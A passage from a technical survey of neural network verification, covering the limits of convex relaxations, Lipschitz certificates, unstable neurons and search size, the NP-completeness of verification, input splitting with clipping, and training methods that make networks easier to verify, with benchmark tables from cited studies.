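The property to prove is that the output stays below 1.2, which is true because the output never exceeds 1. The neuron's input a − b lies between −1 and 1, so the upper line is (a − b + 1)/2. Substituting this line gives an upper bound of (a + b + 1)/2 on the output, which reaches 1.5 at a = b = 1. Changing the slope of the lower line doesn't reduce this bound, and the upper line is already the best possible for a neuron considered in isolation. A single split into the cases a ≥ b and a < b proves the property, because the output is a in the first case and b in the second.

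Rewriting the network does not help either. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) studied a class of functions of several inputs that includes this one. They proved that even the most precise single-neuron relaxation cannot exactly bound any ReLU network that computes a function in this class.

To test how much this limit matters in practice, Salman and colleagues solved the tightest linear program that treats each neuron separately, in experiments that took more than 22 CPU-years. On the network in the table, at ε = 0.03, this reduced the undecided share only from 55% to 45%. They also proved that, for ReLU networks, the corresponding dual methods have the same limit.

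Some methods avoid this limit. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) relaxes the ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it and the known range of each term in that sum. In the example, this adds the constraint ReLU(a − b) ≤ 1 − b, which lowers the bound on the output to exactly 1. Other methods relax several neurons jointly.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that joint relaxations also have limits. In their example, the two outputs u₁ and u₂ of a layer can equal (2, 0) or (0, 2) but never (1, 1), yet any convex relaxation of that layer must include this midpoint. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose true minimum is 1 but which equals 0 at the midpoint. In other networks the error can be arbitrarily large, even when the relaxation treats all neurons in a layer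 together. Dividing the input region into suitable convex pieces restores exact bounds. So if the lower bound is still negative and has stopped improving, the verifier probably needs to split or switch to a tighter relaxation.

### The Lipschitz certificate

A Lipschitz constant gives another lower bound on y*. A number K is a global Lipschitz constant of y if |y(x) − y(x′)| ≤ K‖x − x′‖∞ for every pair of inputs, and a local one if this holds for every pair within a region. In a ReLU network, y is piecewise linear, and the smallest valid K is the largest sum of absolute slopes on any piece. For a local constant, only the pieces that overlap the region count.

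The certificate follows directly. Inside the region, x is at most ε from x₀, so

y(x) ≥ y(x₀) − Kε,

and the property holds whenever the prediction margin y(x₀) is greater than Kε. If L is instead a constant for the individual class scores, two scores can move in opposite directions, and the margin has to exceed 2Lε.

If the margin is 2.0 and ε = 2/255, the certificate proves the property for any K below 255. Suppose one image has a local constant of 100 and another has 240. The lower bounds are then about 1.22 and 0.12, so the certificate proves both properties, but the second bound is much closer to zero. With a loose global estimate of 1,000, the lower bound is −5.84 for both images, so the certificate proves neither property and no longer distinguishes the two images.

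For instances on the same network with the same ε, a global Lipschitz constant K, even an exact one, doesn't improve on the prediction margin for forecasting which will be slow. Kε is the same for all of these instances, so ranking them by y(x₀) − Kε gives the same order as ranking them by margin. K could still help compare different networks, but that comparison may be wrong if the estimates are loose by different factors.

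Even with an exact local Lipschitz constant, a certificate can fail to prove an easy property. In the two-neuron example, the steepest slope is 1 in absolute value and the margin at x = 0 is 0.5, so the certificate covers only ε < 0.5. But y is at least 0.5 at every input. The constant bounds how fast y changes but doesn't capture the direction, and here y rises along the steep piece as x moves away from zero. One pass with a well-chosen slope proved the property for ε = 1.

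### What a better estimate costs

The estimate that takes the least compute is the product of the layers' weight norms. It is loose because it assumes that the worst directions of all the layers line up. In the two-neuron example it gives 2, twice the true value. *ECLipsE* (2024) compares this product with a tighter estimate on random networks. At width 20, the product was 1.2 times the tighter estimate with 2 layers, 2.6 times with 50 and 3.8 times with 75. At width 100, it was 1.2 times with 2 layers and 1.7 times with 100. The tighter estimate is itself only an upper bound, so the product may exceed the true value by more than these ratios. The ratios may also differ for trained networks.

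Computing an exact local Lipschitz constant can take longer than the verification whose time it is supposed to predict. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) reports an average of 98 seconds, with a standard deviation of 104 seconds, for a classifier with 8 inputs and 120 hidden neurons. A faster method took 6 seconds, but its average result was 350, compared with 72 for the exact method.

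Theory also gives a reason not to expect a Lipschitz estimate to be both quick to compute and reliable. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes how to extend a network so that the extended network's Lipschitz constant is nonzero exactly when the original has a positive output for some input. An estimate within any fixed factor of the true constant, however large, would distinguish zero from nonzero and so determine whether such an input exists, which is a verification problem. Even a rough approximation with a guarantee is therefore as hard, in the worst case, as that problem.

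Some verifiers use a Lipschitz constant directly, so a tighter constant can make them faster, as *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) notes of its own method. But this shortens the total time only if finding the tighter constant takes less time than it saves. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024), which verifies controllers for systems with random disturbances, computes its constants in 0.2 seconds. A competing tool usually needed more than 100 seconds to find a tighter one. A typical benchmark in that paper takes 3 to 10 verifier iterations of about 20 seconds each, so the search for a tighter constant could take as long as the verification.

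A limited search found no study that tests whether Lipschitz estimates predict a verifier's running time. Kaulen and colleagues did not include a Lipschitz estimate among their measurements. The case against loose estimates therefore rests on the arguments above, and it is an open question whether a good local estimate would improve a forecast.

### Networks that all have the same constant

NeuroCodeBench 2.0, the benchmark in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, includes 18 small networks whose Lipschitz constant in Euclidean distance is at most 1 by construction. The networks have two to four inputs and two layers of 4 to 24 neurons, and each comes with three true and three false properties, 108 in total. The input region is a box that extends 0.1 in each direction from its centre. With k inputs, its corners are 0.1√k from the centre, so the output can rise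 by at most 0.1√k above its value at the centre. The true properties allow a rise of one, two or four times that amount. In exact arithmetic, the Lipschitz certificate proves all 54 true properties after a single run of each network.

The tools in this study don't use the certificate. They are general software verifiers, which analyse the network's C code and its floating-point rounding, so their times do not carry over to tools like α,β-CROWN. Each had 900 seconds of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per instance. ESBMC, which solved the most instances across the whole benchmark without a wrong verdict, solved 16 of the 108, 10 of them on the networks of width 4. On wider networks, it solved only instances with a false property, which one counterexample is enough to disprove. CBMC solved 55 but returned many wrong verdicts elsewhere in the benchmark. On average, the eight tools solved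 9.8%.

All 18 networks have the same bound of 1, so the bound cannot explain why some instances were harder than others. Width, whether the property holds, and distance from the threshold where it starts to fail matter much more here. ESBMC solved only one of the instances closest to that threshold. On another set of networks, trained to approximate a polynomial, ESBMC solved 6 of 96 instances, and closeness to the threshold made no clear difference.

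ESBMC's memory use rose steadily with width on the Lipschitz-bounded networks. On a third set, which encodes logic problems, it rose at first and then dropped sharply for networks with more than about 6,000 parameters. According to the paper, the runs on these larger networks probably timed out at an earlier stage that uses less memory. Low memory use in a run that timed out is therefore not evidence that the complete run would fit in memory.

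## Unstable neurons and the size of the search

When one bounding pass leaves a property undecided, the verifier usually splits unstable neurons next. The pass has already computed bounds for every neuron, so finding the number of unstable ones, U, takes almost no extra computation. In the evidence below, U correlates with running time more closely than the total number of neurons does. The worst-case size of the search is 2ᵁ, but this is usually far too high to serve as a forecast.

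### From neurons to subproblems

An activation pattern lists whether each ReLU in the network is on or off. *Learning to Split* points out that N ReLUs allow up to 2ᴺ patterns. The verifier can leave stable neurons out of this count, because a neuron that stays on throughout the region also stays on in every part of it. That leaves at most 2ᵁ patterns for U unstable neurons.

With U unstable neurons, a search that splits one neuron at a time and never closes a branch early ends with 2ᵁ fully split subproblems. Including the partly split ones that come before them, it has to bound 2ᵁ⁺¹ − 1 subproblems. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) multiply the number of activation patterns by the time per subproblem to get a worst-case running time in *Clip-and-Verify*. At a hundredth of a second per subproblem, a full search takes 20 seconds with ten unstable neurons, eight months with 30 and about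 700 million years with 60. Each neuron the verifier stabilises beforehand halves the total.

Yet verifiers often solve instances with hundreds of unstable neurons in seconds. One reason is that many patterns cannot occur. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, x₁ lies between −1 and 2, x₂ lies between −2 and 1, and two neurons receive

z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 and z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7.

The first ranges from −2 to 22 and the second from −13 to 5, so both are unstable and there are at most four patterns. But z₁ can be negative only where x₁ is below 1 and x₂ is above 5/7, and z₂ is at most −3 whenever z₁ is negative. The first neuron therefore can't be off while the second is on. If the verifier splits the first neuron and detects this, it doesn't need to split the second in the half where the first is off.

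Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, note that the patterns that do occur correspond to the pieces of the input space on which the network is linear. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each neuron switches along a straight line, and U lines cut a plane into at most 1 + U + U(U − 1)/2 pieces. With 100 unstable neurons, that is at most 5,051 pieces, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) on/off combinations. With more inputs or more layers, the number of pieces can be much larger.

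The other main reason is that branches close early. Suppose the first lower bound is −1.9 and every split raises it by 0.25. After eight levels of splitting, every bound is positive, and the verifier has handled 511 subproblems. If each split raises the bound by only 0.2, it needs ten levels and 2,047 subproblems. In this example, the number of subproblems depends on how far the bound has to rise and how much each split raises it, so it is the same whether the network has 20 unstable neurons or 2,000. Real splits don't all raise the bound by the same amount, but the example shows why U can matter so little.

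Some verifiers also avoid splitting a neuron until they have to. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes how Reluplex first looks for a solution that ignores the ReLUs, then repairs the ReLUs that the solution violates. Reluplex splits a neuron only after repairing it more than a set number of times. If the property is false, the search can stop at the first counterexample, however many patterns remain.

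### Why verification is NP-complete

Every known algorithm takes exponential time on some instances. According to the textbook, Katz and colleagues (2017), who developed Reluplex, proved that verification is NP-hard. More exactly, deciding whether the region contains an input that violates the property is NP-complete for ReLU networks.

This involves two claims. The first is that a yes answer is easy to check, because a single linear program can confirm that a violating input exists, given its activation pattern. The second is that anyone who could answer the question quickly for every network could also quickly solve every other problem whose yes answers are easy to check. Translating one problem already known to be this hard, such as 3-SAT, into a verification question is enough to prove the second claim.

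A 3-SAT formula has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each with three parts joined by "or", such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". The task is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause true. The translation gives the network one input per variable, between 0 for false and 1 for true. For the clause above, it adds the neuron

ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃)) = ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂).

For inputs of 0 or 1, this neuron outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network could cheat by setting every input to one half, which makes every clause neuron output zero. To prevent this, the translation adds a penalty for each variable:

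xᵢ − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1).

The penalty is the distance from xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1. Let y be the sum of all the clause outputs and penalties. No term is negative, so y is zero only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The property y > 0 therefore holds exactly when the formula has no solution.

This needs only one hidden layer, so in the worst case a shallow network can be as hard to verify as a deep one. With n variables and m clauses, the network has n + m unstable neurons but there are only 2ⁿ assignments to try, so 2ᵁ overstates the work even in this case.

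The translation needs one input per variable, so it leaves open whether networks with few inputs are easier to verify. With d inputs and one hidden layer of n neurons, the number of linear pieces grows at most like nᵈ, so for any fixed d a verifier can check them all in polynomial time. But the exponent makes this impractical for more than a handful of inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that this enumeration is essentially the best method in the worst case, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time.

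None of this predicts how long it will take to verify an ordinary trained network, which isn't built to encode a 3-SAT formula. According to the textbook, exact solvers have handled some networks with around 100,000 ReLUs despite the NP-hardness result.

### Five networks and their unstable neurons

That record belongs to Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. Their verifier gives each unstable ReLU a binary variable, 0 for off and 1 for on. Stable ReLUs need no such variable. The verifier then passes the whole problem to a commercial solver, which runs its own branch and bound and solves a linear program at each node of the search.

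The table below gives their averages for five digit classifiers at ε = 0.1, with the search limited to 1,200 seconds. CNN means a convolutional network, and MLP means a fully connected one. The prefixes refer to three methods of training for robustness. "Labels ruled out" is the number of digits that the first bounds exclude as possible answers.

| Network | All ReLUs | Unstable | Always on | Always off | Labels ruled out | Mean time (s) |
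|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP-CNN-A | 4,804 | 121.18 | 1,552.52 | 3,130.30 | 6.57 | 3.52 |
| Adv-MLP-B | 400 | 55.21 | 87.31 | 257.48 | 4.77 | 3.69 |
| LP-CNN-B | 48,064 | 311.96 | 30,175.65 | 17,576.39 | 6.87 | 46.33 |
| Adv-CNN-A | 4,804 | 545.90 | 3,383.30 | 874.80 | 3.14 | 135.74 |
| SDP-MLP-A | 500 | 297.66 | 73.85 | 128.50 | 0.00 | 312.43 |

LP-CNN-A and Adv-CNN-A have the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs each, but were trained differently. Adv-CNN-A has 4.5 times as many unstable neurons and takes 39 times as long to verify. (The paper's text describes the difference in time as "two orders of magnitude", which is too high.) LP-CNN-B is ten times larger than Adv-CNN-A but has fewer unstable neurons and takes about a third of the time.

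This fits an intuition in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018), which trains networks to have fewer unstable neurons. The paper suggests that a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, will probably be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs, all unstable.

Rank correlation measures how well two lists agree in order, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. Across the five networks, mean time has a rank correlation of 0.6 with the number of unstable neurons and −0.05, practically zero, with the total number of ReLUs.

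Five networks are far too few to establish either number. If the times were in random order, the correlation with unstable neurons would still be 0.6 or higher in 21 of the 120 possible orders, or 17.5%. Tjeng and colleagues also give results for six more combinations of network and ε, two of them for colour photographs. Adding these allows a second check, although several rows in the table below share an architecture and so are not independent. "Labels left" is the number of wrong labels, out of nine, that were not ruled out.

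| Rank correlation between | Five networks | All eleven rows |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time and unstable neurons | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Mean time and all ReLUs | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| Mean time and labels left | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Mean search nodes and unstable neurons | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Mean search nodes and labels left | 0.90 | 0.48 |

The number of unstable neurons is still a better predictor than the total number of ReLUs, though by a smaller margin. The number of labels left looks like an excellent predictor on five networks but a mediocre one on eleven, which is a good reason not to base a forecast on the first column.

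### Why the smallest networks include the slowest

SDP-MLP-A is an exception. It has only 500 ReLUs and slightly fewer unstable neurons than LP-CNN-B, but takes nearly seven times as long to verify. Tjeng and colleagues relate verification time to the number of wrong labels the bounds can't rule out, as well as to unstable neurons. For SDP-MLP-A the bounds rule out none, so the solver has to consider all nine wrong digits for every image, compared with about two for LP-CNN-B. Bounds that can't exclude even the least likely digit are probably also very loose, which leaves each split more error to remove.

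Its true average is higher than 312 seconds because about 16% of its runs timed out and were counted as 1,200 seconds each. These runs account for at least 197 of the 312 seconds.

The next step was to set the smallest 90% of the first-layer weights and the smallest 25% of the output weights to zero and rescale the rest. The network still had 500 ReLUs, but the mean time dropped to 22 seconds and timeouts to 0.8%. The error rate on ordinary images rose from 4.2% to 4.9%.

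In practice, the searches visit a tiny fraction of the nodes that are possible in theory. On LP-CNN-A, more than 95% of images needed no branching, and the largest search visited 1,387 nodes, compared with a worst-case limit of about 10³⁶ for 121 unstable neurons. On Adv-CNN-A, the median image also needed no branching, but 5% of images needed at least 3,529 nodes and the largest search visited 50,360. Because a few images account for most of the nodes visited, a network's average number of unstable neurons is a poor predictor of the search size for a particular image.

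For LP-CNN-A, the verifier spends 3.44 of the 3.52 seconds computing bounds and 0.08 searching. LP-CNN-B averages only eight search nodes, so most of its 46 seconds probably also goes to bounding. The number of unstable neurons still affects bounding time, because the verifier starts with intervals and solves linear programs only for neurons that intervals leave unstable. The total number of ReLUs also affects it, since more ReLUs make every linear program larger. A correlation with total time mixes these two effects.

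The number of unstable neurons also depends on how the verifier computes its bounds. Tjeng and colleagues computed the bounds for LP-CNN-A as if every pixel could take any value, and added the real limits on the pixels only for the search. The network and property were the same, but the mean search time rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds and the mean number of nodes from 1.9 to 650. Looser bounds make more neurons look unstable, and they also weaken the linear programs. Counts of unstable neurons are comparable only if they come from the same bounding method.

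### Adding instability on purpose

Comparing trained networks can't show that unstable neurons cause the extra time, because the networks differ in many other ways. Li and Nguyen come closer to showing this with an experiment in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*. Their tool, ReluSplitter, makes stable neurons unstable without changing what the network computes.

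The trick relies on the identity t = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t). Take a neuron whose z lies between 3 and 7, so that it is always on. ReluSplitter picks a number inside that range, say 4.5, and replaces the neuron with two:

a = ReLU(z − 4.5) and b = ReLU(4.5 − z).

A third neuron in an extra layer computes ReLU(a − b + 4.5), which equals ReLU(z) for every z. The input to a now lies between −1.5 and 2.5 and the input to b between −2.5 and 1.5, so both are unstable. The other neurons in the layer pass through the extra layer unchanged.

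This replacement gives the verifier a looser problem to start from. The verifier could treat the original neuron exactly, but if it relaxes a and b separately, the best line below a − b + 4.5 is z − 0.94, which introduces an error of up to 0.94.

The 2ᵁ limit overstates the change. Each replacement adds two unstable neurons, which multiplies the limit by four. But a and b are never on at the same time, and both are off only at z = 4.5, so apart from that boundary, the number of patterns that can occur at most doubles.

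Li and Nguyen took 350 instances from four competition benchmarks, keeping only those that verifiers had solved within 60 or 120 seconds. For each, they made a destabilised version and a control version. The control has the same extra neurons and extra layer, but its settings keep stable neurons stable. This separates the effect of instability from the effect of a larger network. Verifiers had three times the original time limit on both versions, and each measurement is the median of five runs.

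The table shows time relative to the original instance, so 2 means twice as long. (The paper subtracts 1 from these ratios and calls the result the slowdown.)

| Benchmark | Verifier | Control, mean | Destabilised, mean | Destabilised, median | Destabilised, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| ACAS Xu | Marabou | 1.25 | 2.84 | 1.42 | 56.6 |
| ACAS Xu | NeuralSAT | 1.13 | 1.85 | 1.19 | 6.7 |
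| ACAS Xu | nnenum | 1.10 | 1.41 | 1.15 | 4.9 |
| MNIST_FC | α,β-CROWN | 1.07 | 12.61 | 1.10 | 149.8 |
| MNIST_FC | Marabou | 0.77 | 6.59 | 1.72 | 20.0 |
| MNIST_FC | NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 6.39 | 1.29 | 66.2 |
| MNIST_FC | nnenum | 1.58 | 7.49 | 4.73 | 54.7 |
| Oval21 | α,β-CROWN | 1.12 | 2.99 | 1.87 | 26.2 |
| Oval21 | NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 9.83 | 2.63 | 45.5 |
| SRI ResNet | α,β-CROWN | 4.05 | 7.23 | 1.06 | 186.2 |
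| SRI ResNet | NeuralSAT | 1.07 | 4.94 | 1.88 | 79.4 |

In most rows, the control takes about as long as the original, so the extra neurons and layer add little time by themselves. Instability slows verification much more, but very unevenly. On the fully connected digit classifiers of MNIST_FC, α,β-CROWN took 12.6 times as long on average, but its median instance took only 10% longer. Ten of the twelve median slowdowns are below a factor of 2. Li and Nguyen explain that start-up and other fixed overhead takes up most of the time on the easiest instances, and that harder ones tend to slow down more. Extra unstable neurons therefore mainly increase the risk of a very long run, so a forecast that multiplied every expected time by the same factor would be wrong.

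The averages are also too low, because the time limit cuts off the longest runs. On the 41 destabilised MNIST_FC instances, Marabou timed out 13 times, α,β-CROWN three times, nnenum once and NeuralSAT never. Li and Nguyen repeated 55 runs that had timed out on the two convolutional benchmarks, this time with a 20-minute limit, and only seven finished.

The SRI ResNet row needs particular caution because α,β-CROWN timed out on some of the control instances, although it solved both the original and the destabilised versions quickly. The control's high average therefore reflects a quirk of the verifier that Li and Nguyen could not explain. Marabou showed the opposite behaviour on MNIST_FC, solving the larger control networks faster than the originals.

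The experiment gives good evidence that instability slows verifiers down, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of choices in the search. Destabilising a neuron also loosens the bounds, and either effect could cause the delay. In addition, most of the new instability is in the first layer, where the tool made its changes, and instability that training leaves in later layers might affect verifiers differently.

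Ladner and colleagues include ReluSplitter as a benchmark in the 2026 competition, again giving the altered instances three times the time limit. A user could run an original instance and its altered version on their own verifier to see how sensitive it is to the change.

### Splitting the input region

α,β-CROWN hardly slowed down at all on ACAS Xu. The likely reason is that it doesn't search over neurons there. Zhou and colleagues list ACAS Xu among the benchmarks on which α,β-CROWN splits the input region instead, and these networks have only five inputs.

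To split the region, the verifier cuts the box of allowed inputs in half along one input and bounds each half separately. Every neuron's range narrows or stays the same, so some unstable neurons become stable without the verifier choosing a mode for them. Tjeng and colleagues suggest input splitting for this reason. One cut can stabilise many neurons, whereas splitting on a neuron directly fixes only that neuron's mode.

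The weakness of this method is the number of inputs. Suppose the bounds on a piece of width w are wrong by at most Cw, for some constant C. Any piece narrower than y*/C then gets a positive lower bound, where y* is again the true minimum of y. If the original box has width s in each of d directions, the verifier needs at most about

(Cs/y*)ᵈ

pieces. With Cs/y* = 8, that is 64 pieces for two inputs, 32,768 for five and about 10⁷⁰⁸ for the 784 pixels of a digit image. The minimum also matters a great deal. Halving y* multiplies the limit by 2ᵈ, or 32 for five inputs. If y* is exactly zero, the bounds might never become conclusive, whereas splitting neurons always ends eventually.

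Like 2ᵁ, this formula is a worst case. Pieces far from the minimum can be much larger, and some inputs barely affect y and need no cuts. A verifier can choose which input to cut, and *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) allows cuts at any angle. This makes input splitting more like neuron splitting, because a first-layer neuron switches along a flat boundary in the input space, so splitting it also makes a slanted cut through the input region.

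### Billions of subproblems for a few inputs

A network with few inputs can still require a large search. Robustness properties usually cover a tiny box around one image, but a property of a controller may have to hold over every state the machine could plausibly be in. Zhou and colleagues tested such cases with and without clipping, a method that discards parts of the input region that the verifier has already dealt with.

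Clipping reuses the linear bounds from the previous pass. Suppose the pass showed that y is at least 2x₁ − 1 throughout a box where x₁ runs from 0 to 1. The lower limit on y is −1, so the box is undecided, but the property already holds wherever x₁ is above 0.5. The verifier can shrink the box to x₁ ≤ 0.5 before it cuts again. Relaxed clipping only shrinks the box, while complete clipping also recomputes the limits of chosen neurons under the new constraint, which takes longer.

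The totals below cover the verified instances of three competition benchmarks. The lsnc benchmark concerns the stability of neural controllers, and nn4sys concerns networks used in computer systems.

| Benchmark | Method | Instances verified | Subproblems | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | α,β-CROWN | 40 | 142,293,985 | 115 |
| lsnc | with complete clipping | 40 | 5,334,421 | 84 |
| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | 138 | 7,154,387 | 281 |
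| ACAS Xu | with complete clipping | 139 | 1,533,068 | 169 |
| nn4sys | α,β-CROWN | 194 | 4,440,252 | 1,581 |
| nn4sys | with complete clipping | 194 | 2,141,288 | 2,846 |

The 142 million subproblems on lsnc are spread over 40 instances, an average of about 3.6 million each. The verifier processed 1.2 million per second. A large number of subproblems doesn't necessarily mean a long run if the network is small and the GPU can process many of them at once.

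Clipping removed 96% of the subproblems on lsnc but cut the running time by only 27%. On nn4sys, it removed about half of the subproblems, but the run took 80% longer.

One instance accounted for 5.5 million of the 7.2 million ACAS Xu subproblems and took 19 seconds, while the simpler instances averaged about 12,600 subproblems and one second. Another instance, number 65, timed out at 120 seconds without clipping, but the verifier solved it in seven seconds with complete clipping, using 531,381 subproblems.

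Harder control problems require a much larger search. One is to prove that a controller stabilizes a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has a state described by six numbers. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity, and the verifier must show that this quantity falls as the drone moves, across a wide range of positions, angles and speeds.

Without clipping, α,β-CROWN did not finish within three days. The proof took 58 hours and 2.63 billion subproblems with relaxed clipping, and 22 hours and 1.11 billion subproblems with complete clipping. For a version of the problem with a larger region, only complete clipping succeeded, taking 29 hours and about 1.47 billion subproblems.

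Image classifiers can be much larger and still need far fewer subproblems when the proof succeeds. Zhou and colleagues report that β-CROWN, which splits neurons, used an average of about 1,540 subproblems per verified instance on cifar100 and 830 on tinyimagenet, two competition benchmarks of colour photographs. It averaged between eight and nine seconds per verified instance on both. These averages exclude the instances it failed to verify, which would probably have needed many more subproblems. Verification processed roughly 100 to 200 subproblems per second on the photograph classifiers, compared with more than a million per second on the lsnc controllers.

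## How depth, width and training change verification time

A network's designer chooses its depth and width before training, so a forecast based on these alone would be convenient. The best way to test whether such a forecast could work is to compare networks that differ in only one respect. A few comparisons come close to this, although each network also has its own trained weights.

### Three more layers

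Kaulen and colleagues ran three verifiers on two fully connected digit classifiers, labelled 5×100 and 8×100 for their layers and neurons per layer. Neither was trained for robustness. The perturbation size ε was 0.026 and the time limit was 600 seconds. Of the first 1,000 test images, they used only those the network classified correctly, which left 960 instances for the shallower network and 947 for the deeper one.

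| Verifier | Unsolved, 5×100 | Unsolved, 8×100 | GPU hours, 5×100 | GPU hours, 8×100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 92 (9.6%) | 180 (19.0%) | 31.4 | 41.3 |
| VeriNet | 380 (39.6%) | 446 (47.1%) | 66.7 | 76.6 |
| Oval | 530 (55.2%) | 560 (59.1%) | 90.8 | 94.7 |

The extra layers doubled the share of unsolved instances for α,β-CROWN but raised it by only 19% for VeriNet and 7% for Oval, which had already failed on many of the instances. No fixed increase per layer applies across verifiers.

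The average time per solved instance, however, seems to fall with depth. If every unsolved run lasted the full 600 seconds, α,β-CROWN averaged 67 seconds per solved instance on the shallower network and 53 on the deeper one. The average also fell for the other two verifiers. This is probably because instances that took several minutes on the shallower network ran past the limit on the deeper one and dropped out of the average, not because the extra layers made verification faster.

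Comparing the 5×100 and 8×100 networks does not completely isolate the effect of depth, because the deeper network also has 60% more neurons. The study did not include a 5×160 network, which would have had as many neurons as the 8×100 one. By the L²n³/2 formula, a full CROWN pass also takes about 2.6 times as many multiplications on the deeper network, so the verifier may get through fewer subproblems before the time limit. This affects α,β-CROWN only later in the run, because it spent up to the first 240 seconds on an integer-programming solver.

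### Training for stable neurons

Training can have a much larger effect than this, even with the architecture unchanged. Tjeng and colleagues verified two networks of identical shape whose mean verification times differed by a factor of 39.

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues set out to produce such differences on purpose in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. They added a term to the loss for each neuron with limits l and u:

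−tanh(1 + u·l)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. For a stable neuron, u and l have the same sign, so their product is positive and the term is close to −1. For an unstable neuron with l = −2 and u = 3, the product is −6 and the term is almost +1. Reducing the loss therefore tends to push both limits to the same side of zero. The limits come from interval arithmetic, which overestimates the number of unstable neurons, so the penalty applies to every neuron that really is unstable.

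This penalty, called RS loss, gives training almost no signal to stabilise the neuron in the example, because the tanh curve is nearly flat at −5. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) instead penalises the smaller of |l| and u, averaged over the neurons. This smaller value is 2 for the example neuron and falls steadily as the neuron approaches stability. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) tries to move the slope of the upper line, u/(u − l), away from one half and towards 0 or 1, the slopes of a neuron that is off or on.

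Xiao and colleagues used the exact verifier of Tjeng and colleagues to measure the effect of adding RS loss after several simpler steps. The table gives results for a digit classifier at ε = 0.1, and each row adds one step to the row above. Adversarial training means training on the worst inputs an attack can find.

| Training | Test accuracy | Proved robust | Mean solving time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
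| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 |
| Penalty on the size of the weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22.0 |
| Weights below 0.001 set to zero | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.7 |
| ReLUs that rarely switch replaced | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 |
| RS loss | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.5 |

The first row covers 100 images with a limit of one hour each, while the others cover 10,000 images with a limit of 120 seconds each. The shorter limit therefore explains part of the drop from 2,970 seconds to 22. Even so, the verifier proved more than four times the share of images with a thirtieth of the time limit. Zero weights make the linear programs smaller, and Plate and colleagues note that the penalty on weights also increased the share of stable neurons.

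RS loss cut the mean solving time by a factor of 13. But this excludes the 4 to 10 seconds it took to build each problem for the solver. If building took equally long for both networks, the total time fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.3.

The cleanest test varied only the weight on RS loss. Compared with no RS loss, a heavy weight reduced the number of unstable neurons to 16%, made solving 65 times faster, and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. Lighter weights made digit classifiers 4 to 13 times faster to solve and lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

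On colour photographs, verification was only 1.6 to 3.7 times faster, and the loss of accuracy was larger. At ε = 2/255, accuracy fell from 64.6% to 61.1%, and the share of images proved robust barely changed. At ε = 8/255, accuracy fell from 50.7% to 40.5%, but the share proved robust rose from 7.1% to 20.3%.

Xiao and colleagues also applied RS loss to a larger network, with four convolutional layers instead of two. On digits at ε = 0.3, the larger network withstood a strong attack on 93.3% of images, slightly more than the smaller network's 92.1%. Yet the verifier proved the larger network robust on only 59.6% of images, compared with 80.7% for the smaller one. Looser interval bounds may also have contributed to this gap, because memory limits forced the researchers to use them when training the larger network.

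### Training on the bound itself

Certified training puts a verifier's lower bound on the margin into the loss. The most common version uses interval bound propagation (IBP). With two classes, the usual loss for a margin m is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Suppose the margin is 2 on the unperturbed image, an attack reduces it to 0.5, and the IBP lower bound is −3. The ordinary loss is then 0.13, the adversarial loss 0.47 and the certified loss 3.05. The certified loss falls only if the lower bound rises, so training favours weights for which even interval bounds are fairly tight. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, found that certified training also leads to sparser activations, meaning more neurons output zero.

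Pure IBP training costs a lot of accuracy, so newer methods dilute it. MTL-IBP minimises

w × certified loss + (1 − w) × adversarial loss,

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. In the example, the certified loss makes up 87% of the total at w = 0.5 and less than 1% at w = 0.001. A tiny weight can still matter, because interval bounds on a network with little certified training can be extremely loose. If the guaranteed margin were −300, the certified loss would be 300 and would add 0.3 to the total even at w = 0.001.

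SABR, another such method, applies intervals to a small box inside the region, around a point that an attack found. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN for the output, and may shift towards pure intervals during training.

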